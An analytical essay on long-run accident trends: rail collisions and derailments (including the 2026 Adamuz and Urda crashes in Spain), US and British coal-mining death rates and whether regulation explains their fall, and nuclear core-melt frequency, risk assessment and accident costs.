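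In Britain, fatal collisions between trains and road vehicles fell by 3.8% a year, about half as fast as other fatal train accidents. They now cause roughly three times as many deaths, with estimates for 2019 of 2.23 and 0.69. Fatal collisions rose for a time, from 19 in 1977–1981 to 31 in 1982–1986, and Evans suggests this may have been because certain automatic crossings replaced staffed ones. Train protection can do little to prevent these collisions, because a car can drive onto a crossing when the train is already too close to stop.

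Automatic train protection also does nothing about the condition of the track. The last three accidents on Evans's list, at Hatfield in 2000, Potters Bar in 2002 and Grayrigg in 2007, were all derailments caused by a broken rail or faulty points. Two fatal accidents since his list ended also involved the condition of the line. At Carmont in 2020, a train hit debris that heavy rain had washed onto the track, and three people died. At Talerddig in 2024, on a line with continuous supervision, a train slid on slippery rails into another train, and one passenger died.

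### Adamuz and Urda

On 18 January 2026 a high-speed Iryo train derailed near Adamuz, on the line between Madrid and Seville, and an oncoming train hit it. The accident killed 46 people. Sur in English's *Broken track caused Adamuz train crash, black boxes reveal* (2026) gives the sequence from the data recorders. The derailed train struck a set of points, which caused the signalling to switch the neighbouring track to stop, and the oncoming train braked automatically from 216 km/h. The protection system worked, but the collision came only 15 seconds after the derailment, and the oncoming train would have needed about 1.8 kilometres to stop even with hard braking.

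*Adamuz accident investigators warn of risk of another tragedy* (Sáiz-Pardo, 2026) reports that investigators found the rail had probably been broken for about 22 hours and that 47 trains had passed over it. When it broke, the voltage in the track circuit dropped from 2.18 to 1.54 volts and stayed there. The system treated the track as clear because it would raise an alarm only below 0.78 volts, according to *Spanish police report* (Saíz-Pardo and Balín, 2026). Of the 44 broken rails recorded on Spain's high-speed network since 2017, monitoring systems detected 18, track workers found 17 and train drivers found nine.

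The cause of the rail break is still unclear. *Adamuz train crash* (Barbotta, 2026) reports that the rail broke at a weld between a section made in 1989 and one made in 2023. *Los investigadores aseguran que el bache detectado en la vía de Adamuz* (Europa Press) reports that the weld was slightly outside its geometric tolerance, and that a small dip in the track at the same spot had grown by November 2025 and was not measured again before the accident. The investigators were still waiting for the laboratory analysis in late November 2026, according to the same article.

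On 28 October the investigators approved an early recommendation on detecting broken rails. That morning there was a second disaster on the same line, at Urda. Sur in English's *Spain train crash first official report* (2026) describes how the LZB train protection system failed at 8:31 and trains had to continue under different rules. One train could not restart, and 22 minutes after the failure another ran into the back of it at between 160 and 200 km/h, killing 69 people.

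The control centre had mistakenly told the driver of the second train to proceed at normal speed. Sur in English's *Urda rail investigation reveals third train continued on opposite track* (2026) reports that another driver received the same order, recognised the error and insisted on going slowly. This kind of failure had happened before. Three weeks earlier, Iryo's chief executive had told the Spanish Senate that LZB dropouts were the most frequent problem on the line, according to El Periódico de Ceuta's *El AVE chocó contra el Iryo a al menos 160 km/h*. The investigators have not yet determined the cause.

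LZB is designed to stop trains when it fails. This is safe while they are stationary, but staff may then have to move them without its protection. Suppose a protection system cuts the risk of collision to a hundredth of its former level while it works, but is out of service 1% of the time. About half of the remaining risk then comes from that 1%, even if staff are as careful as they were before the system existed. The share is higher if they have come to rely on it.

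The two Spanish accidents killed 115 people, seven times the expected total for all of Europe in 2019 under Evans's model. The number of accidents is less unusual, since Europe should still have two or three fatal collisions or derailments a year if his trend has continued and traffic has stayed the same.

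## Coal mining in the United States and Britain: a century of falling deaths

In 1907, the deadliest year in American coal mining, 3,242 of about 680,000 coal miners died in accidents. In 2025, eight of about 62,000 died. These figures come from *Coal Fatalities for 1900 Through 2025*, a table from the federal regulator, the Mine Safety and Health Administration (MSHA). It lists the number of miners and deaths for every year, a much longer record than those for aviation and railways. The rates below are calculated from it.

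| Period | Deaths | Deaths per 1,000 miners per year | Average change per year since the period before |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1901–1910 | 22,739 | 3.67 | – |
| 1911–1920 | 24,680 | 3.29 | −1.1% |
| 1921–1930 | 22,252 | 2.94 | −1.1% |
| 1931–1940 | 12,528 | 2.25 | −2.6% |
| 1941–1950 | 10,907 | 2.23 | −0.1% |
| 1951–1960 | 4,512 | 1.57 | −3.5% |
| 1961–1970 | 2,597 | 1.75 | +1.1% |
| 1971–1980 | 1,420 | 0.68 | −9.0% |
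| 1981–1990 | 877 | 0.45 | −4.1% |
| 1991–2000 | 426 | 0.32 | −3.3% |
| 2001–2010 | 328 | 0.27 | −1.6% |
| 2011–2020 | 140 | 0.14 | −6.6% |
| 2021–2025 | 49 | 0.15 | +1.2% |

The rate has fallen 24-fold, but the percentages in the last column vary too much for a single exponential to fit. In the sixty years to 1961–1970, the rate fell by only 1.2% a year, a pace that halves it in 56 years. It then fell by more than 60% in a decade. From 1961–1970 to 2011–2020 it fell by an average of 5% a year, halving about every 14 years, but it has barely changed since about 2011.

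The table includes office workers from 1973 onwards. They rarely die in mining accidents, so adding them lowers the rate, but not by enough to explain the drop. The rate had already fallen from 1.80 in 1970 to 0.96 in 1972. Even if office workers made up a tenth of the later totals, leaving them out would raise the figure for 1971–1980 only to about 0.75.

### Explosions, roof falls and their remedies

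Coal gives off methane, which miners call firedamp. The gas can explode when it makes up about 5% to 15% of the air. The first explosion may be small, but it lifts coal dust off the floor and walls, the dust ignites, and the flame can travel through kilometres of tunnel. In December 1907 an explosion at Monongah, West Virginia, killed a reported 362 men and boys.

To limit explosions, mines use fans to dilute the methane and carry it out. Miners spread powdered rock, usually limestone, over the coal dust, so that a blast lifts a mixture that won't burn. Manufacturers developed explosives and electrical equipment that regulators call "permissible" because they don't ignite methane. According to CDC's *Achievements in Public Health, 1900-1999*, a review by the US public health agency, explosions killed an average of 477 people a year in 1906–1910 and fewer than 3 a year in 1991–1995. After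 allowing for the smaller workforce, the death rate from explosions fell more than 30-fold, while the total death rate fell 11-fold.

Explosions caused less than a fifth of coal mining deaths even in 1906–1910. Falling rock killed more miners than anything else, usually one or two at a time. Miners used to hold up the roof with timber props, but from the late 1940s they increasingly used roof bolts. These are steel rods anchored in holes drilled up into the rock, and they clamp its thin layers together into one thick beam. Bolts also leave the floor clear for machines. The CDC credits new roof supports and better mine design with reducing deaths from roof falls, but notes that machines brought new dangers.

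Surface mining avoids most of these hazards because it removes the rock above the coal, leaving no roof to fall and no tunnel where gas can collect.

Most of these remedies are much older than the steep fall of the 1970s. CDC dates the first big reductions in explosion deaths to before 1920, and mines adopted roof bolts widely in the 1950s. Yet Weeks and Fox (1983), in *Fatality Rates and Regulatory Policies in Bituminous Coal Mining, United States, 1959-1981*, found no decline in the death rate of underground miners between 1950 and 1969. (Bituminous coal is the soft coal that made up most American production at the time.) If technology alone had driven the decline, the death rate should have fallen especially fast in those twenty years.

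### Why the rate rose before 1969

A safety law that Congress passed in 1952 may partly explain the poor record of the 1950s and 1960s. It strengthened federal regulation of underground mines but exempted those with fewer than 15 underground workers. *The Economics of Safety Legislation in Underground Coal Mining* (Henderson 1976), a doctoral thesis sceptical of regulation, found that production then shifted towards exempt mines. The average underground bituminous mine shrank from 39 workers in 1953 to 17 in 1963.

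From 1950 to 1965, mines with fewer than ten workers had about 2.5 times as many deaths per hour worked as mines with 20 or more. The smaller mines' share of bituminous output rose from 2.3% before the law to 5.3% afterwards, and their share of working hours rose by more because they were less productive. On these figures, the shift alone would have raised the underground death rate by roughly 9%. In MSHA's table, the rate for all coal miners rose by 11% between 1948–1952 and 1956–1965. The growth of small mines could therefore account for most of the increase, even if none of them became more dangerous.

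It is less certain that the law caused that growth, because Henderson compares the years before and after it, and other things also favoured small mines. Many were non-union and didn't pay the per-ton royalty that unionised companies owed to the union's welfare fund.

Congress ended the exemption in 1966. Henderson used the earlier relationship between deaths, output and the death rate in larger mines to predict 40, 48 and 36 deaths in mines with fewer than ten workers for 1967, 1968 and 1969. The actual numbers were 21, 25 and 16. None of the three differences is statistically significant at the usual 95% level, but deaths were lower than predicted in every year, and the extra danger of small mines compared with large ones also shrank.

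### The 1969 Act

In November 1968 an explosion in a mine at Farmington, West Virginia, killed 78 miners. Congress responded with the Federal Coal Mine Health and Safety Act of 1969, which took effect on 30 March 1970, according to ISHN's *Historic coal mine safety law turns 45* (2015). The act required four inspections a year in every underground mine, roof support in all active passages, a minimum flow of air, and methane tests every 20 minutes where miners used electrical equipment. Inspectors could order people out of a dangerous area immediately, whereas earlier law had often required them to give the operator 90 days to fix the problem.

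The death rate halved between 1966–1970 and 1971–1975. In MSHA's historical summary, deaths per 200,000 hours worked fell from 0.20 in 1970 to 0.059 in 1980. Deaths per miner fell by the same 71% over that period.

The timing is consistent with the law having lowered the death rate, but several other changes could have lowered it at the same time. The shift to surface mining, the most obvious of these, does not explain the 43% fall between 1969 and 1973, because the share of miners working underground barely changed. Henderson's figures put about 96,000 people in underground bituminous mines in 1969 and 111,000 in 1973, which is 72% and 73% of all the coal miners in MSHA's table.

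The closure of small mines doesn't explain the fall in the death rate either. The number of underground bituminous mines fell by half between 1969 and 1973, and Henderson attributes much of this to the cost of complying with the new rules. But mines with fewer than ten workers employed so few of the country's miners that closing all of them would have lowered the overall death rate by only a few per cent.

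Henderson's explanation is that the law changed how miners spent their time. If they spend two hours of an eight-hour shift on safety tasks that carry no risk, deaths per hour fall by 25%, even though digging coal is as dangerous as before. He therefore prefers deaths per ton of coal, which only continued their earlier decline, and concludes that the Act had no effect on deaths.

Henderson's point about compliance time is a good one, but the effect is too small to explain the whole fall. The earlier trend predicted 1.05 deaths per million hours underground in 1973. The actual rate was 0.49, below the 95% range of the prediction. For compliance time alone to produce that result, miners would have had to spend more than half their working time on riskless tasks. Output per worker per day was a little over a quarter below its own trend, so lost production time could explain at most about half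 of the fall. Henderson's data also end in 1973, less than four years after the Act took effect, and the rate kept falling for the rest of the decade.

Other econometric studies are more favourable to regulation. Lewis-Beck and Alford (1980), in *Can Government Regulate Safety?*, used an interrupted time-series analysis, which tests whether the level or slope of a trend changes after a new law. They found that the laws of 1941 and 1969 both significantly reduced the death rate. The 1941 result is harder to interpret. Deaths per 1,000 miners rose to 2.98 in 1943 and fell to 1.21 by 1949, but this rate doesn't account for hours worked, so longer hours during the war and shorter ones afterwards would produce some of the rise and fall.

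Studies of this kind can't separate the effect of a law from the effects of anything else that happened in the same year. Boden (1985), in *Government regulation of occupational safety*, avoided part of this problem by comparing 535 underground mines between 1973 and 1975, all under the same law. He estimated that 25% more inspections would have reduced fatal accidents by 13%. Inspectors tend to spend more time in dangerous mines, so a comparison that didn't correct for this would probably understate the effect of inspections.

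The sceptics have a stronger case on other points. *Safety regulation and firm size*, an article in the Journal of Law and Economics, reports that the 1969 Act lowered productivity, forced some small mines to close and was followed by more non-fatal accidents. It therefore warns against judging the law by deaths alone. However, Henderson points out that the government began counting more kinds of injury in April 1972, which may explain the apparent increase in non-fatal accidents.

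An analysis from the libertarian Cato Institute finds no reliable evidence that the next major law, in 1977, made mines any safer. The annual figures give this some support, since the death rate fell by about 15% a year from 1970 to 1977 but by less than 5% a year over the following decade. The slowdown doesn't prove that the 1977 law failed, because nobody knows what would have happened without it, but it does make the 1969 Act the much better example of regulation saving lives. The 1969 Act probably caused a large part of the fall in the 1970s. It is unclear how large, because the Act combined new equipment rules, inspections and penalties, and mine operators may have become more careful after Farmington anyway.

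The shift to surface mining explains more of the decline over the longer run, but still only part of it. If the share of miners working underground had fallen from three quarters to a half, with the underground death rate unchanged and no deaths in surface mining, the overall death rate would have fallen by a third. It actually fell by 92% between 1961–1970 and 2011–2020.

### Deaths from dust

Accident rates leave out black lung, a disease that killed more miners than accidents did. It develops when years of breathing coal dust scar the lungs. According to figures collected in *A systematic review and meta-analysis on international studies of prevalence*, black lung killed about 1,106 people a year in the United States in 1968–1972 and 300 a year in 2002–2006. Mining accidents killed about 222 and 31 people a year in the same periods. Deaths from black lung fell more slowly than accidental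 deaths, and outnumbered them five to one in the first period and nearly ten to one in the second.

Part of the reason is that most people who die of black lung inhaled the dust decades earlier. The 1969 Act set the first federal limits on dust, and the disease became much rarer among working miners. But *A Scourge Returns*, an article on black lung in Appalachia, describes how a doctor who read miners' X-rays for the federal screening programme began to see more severe cases again in the early 2000s.

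### The plateau since 2011

The last clear improvement in the accident rate came around 2010. Congress passed another safety law after a series of disasters in 2006, and inspectors increased their time per coal mine from 154 hours in 2007 to 257 in 2010, according to MSHA's summary statistics. An explosion at the Upper Big Branch mine in West Virginia killed 29 miners in April 2010, but the accident rate in 2011 was less than half the 2007 rate.

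The death rate has shown no sign of falling further since then. It was 0.141 per 1,000 miners in 2011–2015 and 0.151 in 2021–2025. Only 88 and 49 miners died in those periods, and the 95% interval for the underlying change runs from a fall of 2.8% a year to a rise of 4.2%. The interval is slightly too narrow because some accidents kill several people, but it excludes the 5% a year by which the rate had been falling since the 1960s. So the slowdown is probably real, and the evidence for it is better than the evidence for the recent flat stretch in aviation.

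Coal mining's death rate has also levelled off when measured by hours worked instead of by number of miners. MSHA's yearly rates averaged 0.016 deaths per 200,000 hours in 2011–2015 and 0.017 in 2021–2025. The rate in American mines for metals, stone and other minerals has levelled off too, at about 0.011. Those mines are different workplaces, so their lower rate doesn't prove that coal mines could match it, but their similar plateau makes it less likely that coal's is due only to the industry's decline.

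### British mining disasters since 1851

Statisticians know British coal mining mainly through a list of 191 disasters between 1851 and 1962, each of which killed at least ten people. Teachers use the list to explain change-point analysis, which estimates when the rate of an event changed, and researchers still test new methods on it, as in *Efficient model exploration with the integrated nested Laplace approximation* (2026).

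The simplest version assumes that the yearly number of disasters follows a Poisson distribution with one average up to some year and a different average afterwards. Bradley (2022), in *British Coal Mining Disaster Data*, sets out the calculation. Suppose the break comes after k of the 112 years, with S₁ disasters before it and S₂ after it. The best estimates of the two averages are S₁/k and S₂/(112 − k). Apart from a constant, the logarithm of the probability of the observed data is then

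ℓ(k) = S₁ ln(S₁/k) + S₂ ln[S₂/(112 − k)]

The analyst calculates ℓ(k) for every possible year. If all years were equally likely beforehand, the probability that the break happened in a given year is e raised to the power ℓ(k) for that year, divided by the sum of the same quantity over all years. The most likely break comes after 1891. There were 127 disasters in the 41 years through 1891, or 3.1 a year, and 64 in the following 71 years, or 0.9 a year. The observed counts are about 10¹⁵ times as probable with two averages as with one, so the rate certainly changed.

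The rate didn't necessarily fall suddenly. The model allows only one step, so it will find one even in a smooth decline. *Locally adaptive smoothing with Markov random fields and shrinkage priors* (2015) notes that one can't tell by eye whether the fall was abrupt or gradual. *Variational Inference for Gaussian Process Modulated Poisson Processes* (2014), which fits a smooth curve, shows the rate declining throughout 1870–1890. Other models allow more than one step, and according to *Product Partition Dynamic Generalized Linear Models* (2021), most studies find one break between about 1885 and 1895 and another around 1945.

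The cause is even less certain than the date. The smooth decline coincides with safety laws passed in 1872 and 1887. *Hidden Markov Model Applications in Change-Point Analysis* (2012) puts the breaks at 1886 and 1947. It cites an earlier suggestion that the first had to do with falling labour productivity and the rise of the Miners' Federation, a trade union. Britain nationalised its coal mines in 1947, the year of the second break. A change-point model can help rule out causes that came too late, but it can't distinguish between causes that came within a few years of each other.

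The list also counts disasters per year without adjusting for the size of the workforce, which grew until 1920, when it reached 1.27 million. The risk of disaster per miner must therefore have fallen further by then than the raw count suggests, and probably more gradually.

### British deaths since 1900

*Forgotten fatalities* (Roberts, Carter and colleagues, 2021) provides the best long record of all fatal accidents, including those that killed one person. It counts 49,187 deaths in British coal mining in peacetime years from 1900 to 2019 and compares the risk with that of the general workforce. Multiplying its two sets of figures gives approximate death rates for miners, shown here beside the American rates for the nearest decade.

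| Period | General British workforce, deaths per 100,000 a year | Coal miners' risk relative to it | British coal miners, deaths per 100,000 a year | American coal miners, deaths per 100,000 a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1920s | 16 | 5.7 times | 91 | 294 |
| 1970s | 3.0 | 7.9 times | 24 | 68 |
| 2010s | 0.5 | 48 times | 24 | 14 |

Between the 1920s and the 1970s, the death rate in British coal mines fell by about 2.7% a year, halving every 26 years. The American rate fell at nearly the same average pace, but most of the fall came at the end of the period. The rate for British miners fell slightly more slowly than the rate for all British workers, so miners' relative risk rose even as their jobs became much safer.

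The causes of death also changed. In South Wales, roof falls and explosions caused 55% of the 10,891 deaths between 1900 and 1938, but only 24% of the 102 deaths between 1970 and 1978. As in the United States, deaths from hazards with specific remedies fell fastest.

British mines kept getting safer after the 1970s. Government figures in Hansard (1988), the record of Parliament, give a rate of 29.9 deaths per 100,000 in 1970 and an average of about 14 over the three years to March 1988, slightly below the American rate of 15 in 2021–2025. British miners worked mostly in deep mines, so nearly forty years ago a mostly underground industry had already reached roughly the death rate that American coal mining has not improved on since 2011.

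The apparent return to 24 deaths per 100,000 in the 2010s, after privatisation, is based on seven deaths in an industry that had shrunk to a few thousand workers. With so few deaths, the underlying rate could have been anywhere from about 10 to 50.

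## Nuclear power: fewer accidents, and a dispute over the rarest ones

The decline in coal mining's accident rate can be measured from tens of thousands of deaths, but nuclear power has had only two to ten severe accidents, depending on who is counting, in more than 20,000 reactor-years (a reactor-year is one reactor in service for one year). Moderately costly nuclear accidents have clearly become rarer since the 1960s. It is much less clear whether core melts, the worst kind of accident, have too.

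### How a core melts

Uranium fuel keeps producing heat after the chain reaction stops, because the fragments of the split atoms are radioactive. An hour after shutdown this heat is still more than 1% of full power, or over 30 megawatts in a large reactor, so operators have to keep cooling the fuel for days. If cooling fails for long enough, the water boils off and the fuel overheats and melts.

A reactor core can melt without harming anyone outside the plant. The fuel sits in sealed metal tubes inside a steel vessel with walls up to 30 centimetres thick, according to the World Nuclear Association's *Safety of Nuclear Power Reactors*. In most plants, a reinforced concrete building called the containment surrounds the vessel. At Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, about half the core melted in 1979, but the containment held. The reactor at Chernobyl in Soviet Ukraine had no such building, and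 in 1986 an explosion and fire spread radioactive material across much of Europe. At Fukushima Daiichi in Japan, a tsunami cut off cooling in 2011. Three cores melted, and a large amount of radioactive material escaped.

Governments rate such events on the seven-level International Nuclear Event Scale (INES), where each level is about ten times as severe as the one below. Levels 1 to 3 are "incidents" and levels 4 to 7 are "accidents" (Escobar Rangel and Lévêque, 2012, *How did Fukushima-Daiichi core meltdown change the probability of nuclear accidents?*). Three Mile Island is at level 5, and Chernobyl and Fukushima are at level 7.

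### Calculating the risk in advance

Engineers can't wait for several meltdowns to find out how safe a reactor is, so they estimate the risk from its parts. This method is called probabilistic risk assessment. They start with an event that could lead to an accident, such as a loss of outside power, and list the combinations of further failures that would leave the core without cooling. The frequency of each sequence is

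f = f₀ × p₁ × p₂ × …

Here f₀ is how often the starting event happens, and each p is the probability that a particular safety system fails, given the earlier failures. The sum over all sequences is the core damage frequency.

Suppose a plant loses outside power once every ten years and has two backup generators, each of which fails to start one time in 100. If these failures are independent, the plant loses all power once in 100,000 years. But if one in twenty of each generator's failures has a cause that disables both, such as contaminated fuel, the plant loses all power about once in 17,000 years. The low numbers in risk assessments come largely from multiplying small probabilities, so they are sensitive to shared causes.

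*Estimating the frequency of nuclear accidents* (Raju, 2014) applies this point to Fukushima, which had 13 backup diesel generators. If each had a 1 in 10 chance of failing in a given year, independently of the others, the chance of losing exactly 12 would be roughly 1 in 100 billion. The tsunami disabled 12 of them at once. Modern assessments include shared causes, but someone has to think of each one and estimate how often it occurs.

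The first large assessment, which the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) published in 1975, put the chance of a core melt at 1 in 20,000 per reactor-year. A 2008 industry report put the American figure at about 1 in 50,000. Manufacturers claim far lower rates for new designs. Raju quotes 1 in 1.4 million for the French EPR and 1 in 2 million for Westinghouse's AP1000.

### Fewer costly accidents, but a few enormous ones

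INES ratings are a poor basis for checking such claims because many known accidents don't have one. In *Reassessing the safety of nuclear power*, Wheatley, Sovacool and Sornette (2016) instead compared accidents by their cost in dollars, including a monetary value for lives lost. They collected 216 events from 1952 to 2014 across the whole industry, including fuel factories and waste sites. Only about half had INES ratings. They based their accident rates on the 104 events that cost at least $20 million, since smaller ones are more likely to be missing from the records.

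The rate of costly accidents per reactor fell from the 1970s onwards and dropped sharply after Chernobyl. *Of Disasters and Dragon Kings* (Wheatley, Sovacool and Sornette, 2017) estimates that it has since been roughly stable at 0.003 per reactor-year, or a little over one accident a year worldwide.

Meanwhile, the largest accidents got much larger. Chernobyl and Fukushima together cost nearly five times as much as the other 173 events in the 2017 analysis. For accidents after Three Mile Island, the study fits a Pareto distribution, in which the probability that an event costs more than x is

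P(cost > x) = (x₀/x)^α

for costs above a threshold x₀. The estimate of α is between 0.5 and 0.6. With α = 0.55 and a threshold of $20 million, 28% of events cost more than $200 million, 8% more than $2 billion and 0.6% more than $200 billion. Each tenfold increase in cost makes an event only about 3.5 times rarer, so the biggest events contribute most of the expected loss. Statisticians call such a distribution heavy-tailed. When α is below 1 and nothing limits the cost, the average is infinite. In practice something does limit it, but the average of past losses is still a bad guide to future ones, because a single accident can cost more than all the earlier ones combined.

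Wheatley and colleagues argue that the largest accidents are too big even for this distribution. They call these accidents "dragon kings" and take them as evidence of a separate process in which failures run out of control. Their forecasts depend heavily on whether dragon kings are included. They estimate a 1% chance each year of losses above $54 billion if there are 0.002 events per reactor-year and no dragon kings, but that threshold rises to $332 billion with 0.003 events and dragon kings. A handful of disasters is weak evidence for a separate category, although radiation releases show a similar pattern.

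The study also found that the median cost of an event fell by a factor of about 3.5 after Three Mile Island. Part of that drop may come from better reporting of small accidents rather than better safety. Costs also depend on political decisions, because evacuating more people makes an accident more expensive.

Evans found no trend in the number of deaths per accident on British trains, so the falling accident rate was a fair guide to the falling harm. With nuclear power, the number of costly events could halve while the expected loss stayed almost the same, if the reduction came from the less expensive events, so the event rate isn't a fair guide to harm.

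### How often cores melt

Rose and Sweeting (2016), in *How safe is nuclear power?*, estimated one core melt per 3,704 reactor-years. They divided four accidents by the 14,766 reactor-years up to the end of 2011. The four are Chapelcross in Scotland in 1967, Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima. Fukushima counts once because one tsunami caused all three meltdowns. A longer chapter, *Severe Nuclear Accidents and Learning Effects*, gives a wide 95% interval, from one per 1,442 reactor-years to one per 13,548.

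At one core melt per 3,704 reactor-years, the world's current fleet of about 440 reactors would average one every 8.4 years, with a confidence interval of 3.3 to 31 years. If accidents are independent and the rate is constant, the chance of at least one in ten years is 1 − e^(−10/8.4), or 70%.

Some commentators have confused expected numbers with probabilities. After Fukushima, two French writers calculated 1.22 expected accidents in Europe over thirty years and called an accident a certainty, but their assumptions imply a probability of about 70%. They also counted each Fukushima reactor separately, which overstates how often a disaster occurs somewhere in Europe.

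The world's reactors have run for at least another 5,200 reactor-years since the end of 2011 without a known core melt. At Rose and Sweeting's rate, the chance of no melts in that time is about one in four, so the record is only weak evidence against their estimate. Adding those years lowers the rate to about one melt per 5,000 reactor-years and raises the average interval between melts from 8 years to 11.

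The choice of which accidents to count makes a bigger difference. Raju leaves out Chapelcross but includes partial melts at Saint-Laurent in France in 1969 and 1980 and at Greifswald in East Germany in 1989. Escobar Rangel and Lévêque use a list that adds accidents at early test and demonstration reactors. The table shows the effect of each choice, using 20,000 reactor-years throughout.

| Accidents counted | Number | Reactor-years per accident | Average interval for 440 reactors |
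|---|---|---|---|
| Chernobyl and Fukushima | 2 | 10,000 | 23 years |
| These two, Three Mile Island and Chapelcross | 4 | 5,000 | 11 years |
| Chernobyl, Fukushima, Three Mile Island, Saint-Laurent (twice) and Greifswald | 6 | 3,333 | 7.6 years |
| The same six, with each melted reactor at Fukushima counted separately | 8 | 2,500 | 5.7 years |
| The same six, Chapelcross and three early test or demonstration reactors | 10 | 2,000 | 4.5 years |

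Raju prefers to count the three Fukushima reactors separately, because each contributes operating time to the denominator. That is the right count for estimating the risk to an individual reactor, but Fukushima should count once when estimating the time between disasters.

### Whether the rate is falling

All these averages treat a 1960 reactor as equivalent to a 2010 one. Escobar Rangel and Lévêque applied four models to the same ten accidents, counting Fukushima as one accident, and compared the estimated risk per reactor-year just before and just after Fukushima.

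| Model | Estimate for 2010 | Estimate for 2011 |
|---|---|---|
| Constant rate | 1 in 1,600 | 1 in 1,500 |
| Constant rate, combined with an earlier US risk assessment | 1 in 2,500 | 1 in 2,300 |
| Same percentage fall every year | 1 in 103,000 | 1 in 31,000 |
| Recent years weighted more heavily | 1 in 23,000 | 1 in 510 |

In the third model, the rate falls by 11% a year (95% interval about 6% to 16%), which would halve it every six years, a faster decline than in aviation. Escobar Rangel and Lévêque prefer the last model, in which safety can improve or deteriorate over time and old accidents gradually lose influence. They write in their abstract that Fukushima increased the estimated risk tenfold, but the figures in the paper imply a 44-fold increase. A rate of 1 in 510 would mean almost one core melt a year worldwide. The model would lower that estimate after each year without an accident,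 but a method whose estimate changes so much after one accident isn't a reliable guide to the underlying risk.

The evidence for a decline also depends on the early accidents. Nine of the ten happened in the first 10,000 reactor-years and one in the second 10,000. If the rate had been constant, the chance of at least nine falling in the first half would be about 1%. But three of those nine happened at test or demonstration reactors between 1959 and 1966. The same calculation gives 11% for Raju's list, where five of six accidents happened in the first half, and 31% for Rose and Sweeting's, where three of four did. The rate has probably fallen, since all three lists have more accidents in the first half, but the accidents at ordinary power stations are too few to prove it.

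Rose and Sweeting looked for evidence of learning in less severe events, using a list of 16 from the Guardian newspaper, all at INES level 2 or above. They found no significant decline, but the result is weak because their estimate is compatible with anything from a sixfold fall to a fourfold rise over the period.

Sovacool's larger list of 99 events shows the rate falling from 0.010 per reactor-year in 1963 to 0.004 in 2010, a decline of about 2% a year, while total operating experience grew more than 150-fold. Rose and Sweeting consider this a small improvement for so much experience, and think it supports the theory that complex plants can't avoid major accidents. However, 54 of the events happened at American reactors, more than three times as many as there would have been at the rate elsewhere. Either American reactors were more dangerous or their accidents were more likely to become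 public. If reporting also improved over time, the true decline would be steeper than 2% a year.

### Do the accidents refute the risk assessments?

Raju argues that the accident record contradicts the industry's risk estimates. If every reactor had been as safe as Westinghouse claims the AP1000 is, the expected number of core melts in the 15,247 reactor-years up to the end of 2012 would have been 0.008. By his lower count, there were six. Treating all possible rates as equally likely at the start, he calculates a probability of about 3 × 10⁻¹⁹ that the true rate is as low as Westinghouse's figure.

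But the accidents happened at older reactors, which nobody claims were as safe as an AP1000. To account for this, Raju repeats the test with an accident rate that falls exponentially as the industry gains experience. The probability rises to about 10⁻¹², which is still negligible.

The weakness of this second test is that it limits total improvement to a factor of 50. According to the World Nuclear Association, the calculated frequency of a large radioactive release is 1,600 times lower for the newest reactors than for the first generation as originally built. The steady-decline model of Escobar Rangel and Lévêque implies a 360-fold fall in core melts between 1960 and 2011. Raju's limit therefore rules out in advance much of the improvement manufacturers claim. His calculation shows that their figures can't describe past reactors, but it is much weaker evidence about new designs with little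 operating history.

It is better to test an assessment against the record of the kind of reactors it covered. The 1975 study examined typical American reactors. By the end of 2011, the United States had accumulated 3,731 reactor-years and one core melt at an ordinary power reactor. At the study's rate of one melt per 20,000 reactor-years, the expected number of melts was 0.19 and the chance of at least one was 17%, so the American record is compatible with the study. Worldwide, the same rate gives 0.74 expected melts by 2011, and the chance of four or more is under 1%. The 1975 figure was too optimistic for the world as a whole, which included the Chernobyl design and a plant with poor protection against tsunamis.

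Raju also points out that manufacturers don't behave as if they trust their own numbers. Indian law limited compensation for an accident to about 25 billion rupees. At the claimed accident rate of 1 in 10 million a year for the Russian reactors at Kudankulam, insuring that sum should cost about 2,500 rupees a year, or roughly $40. Yet foreign suppliers refused to accept even limited liability. They may have feared that a future government would ignore the limit, but the premium should still have been small if accidents were as rare as they claimed.

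Aviation has had a similar failure. Raju reports that Boeing expected the lithium-ion batteries in its 787 to vent smoke once in 10 million flight hours, but they did so twice in the first 52,000.

The World Nuclear Association, which represents the industry, counts only Chernobyl and Fukushima as major accidents and describes the risk as "low and declining". It notes that most other core melts happened in military or experimental reactors and caused no hazard outside the plant. This is a reasonable objection to the longer lists of accidents. The 1969 accident at Saint-Laurent, for example, melted 50 kilograms of fuel and has little in common with Chernobyl. The industry can also point out that nuclear power kills far fewer people than coal per unit of electricity.

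The industry's record of predicting consequences is less reassuring. In January 2011, according to Raju, the association stated that even a core melt with a broken containment could not cause a major radiological disaster at any Western-designed reactor. The Fukushima accident happened two months later, and the association now concedes that its claim "did not apply to all" such designs. It also says that radiation from Fukushima killed nobody, but that leaves out deaths from the evacuation, of which Wheatley and colleagues cite at least 573.

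### What changed after Three Mile Island and Fukushima

The accident at Three Mile Island became serious because a relief valve stuck open and the operators, misled by their instruments, cut back the emergency cooling water. Eighteen months earlier, the same kind of valve had stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, and operators there had made a similar mistake. Davis-Besse was running at low power and its core was unharmed, but the warning didn't reach the operators at Three Mile Island. After the accident, American utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations to inspect plants and share such lessons. The NRC required better control rooms, emergency procedures and operator training.

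Escobar Rangel and Lévêque write that evidence of waves higher than 10 metres in the area around Fukushima emerged in the 1980s, after the plant was built, and that neither the operator nor the regulator acted on it. After the accident, Japan shut down its reactors, replaced the regulator and required stronger protection before any restart. The NRC ordered American plants to prepare portable equipment that could keep the core cool if the built-in systems failed. A pump stored elsewhere is less likely to fail in the same flood as the built-in systems, so the order addresses the shared causes of failure that make risk assessments too optimistic.

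The accident record is still too short to show how much these changes helped. By the rule of three, 5,200 reactor-years without a core melt put an upper limit of about 1 in 1,700 per reactor-year on the rate since 2011. Rose and Sweeting's estimate for the earlier period, 1 in 3,704, is already below that limit. The current fleet would need about 25 years without a core melt to bring the limit down to that estimate.

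### Whether near misses are still declining

Near misses are more common than accidents and could provide an earlier answer. The NRC has tracked what it calls accident precursors since 1979, after an expert review of its 1975 study. Analysts enter the failures that happened into a model of the plant and calculate the probability that core damage would have followed. An event generally counts as a precursor if this probability is at least 1 in a million, and as a "significant" precursor if at least 1 in 1,000. In July 2024, for example, a reactor at the South Texas Project lost outside power and its emergency generators started. The analysts put the chance of core damage at 4 in a million.

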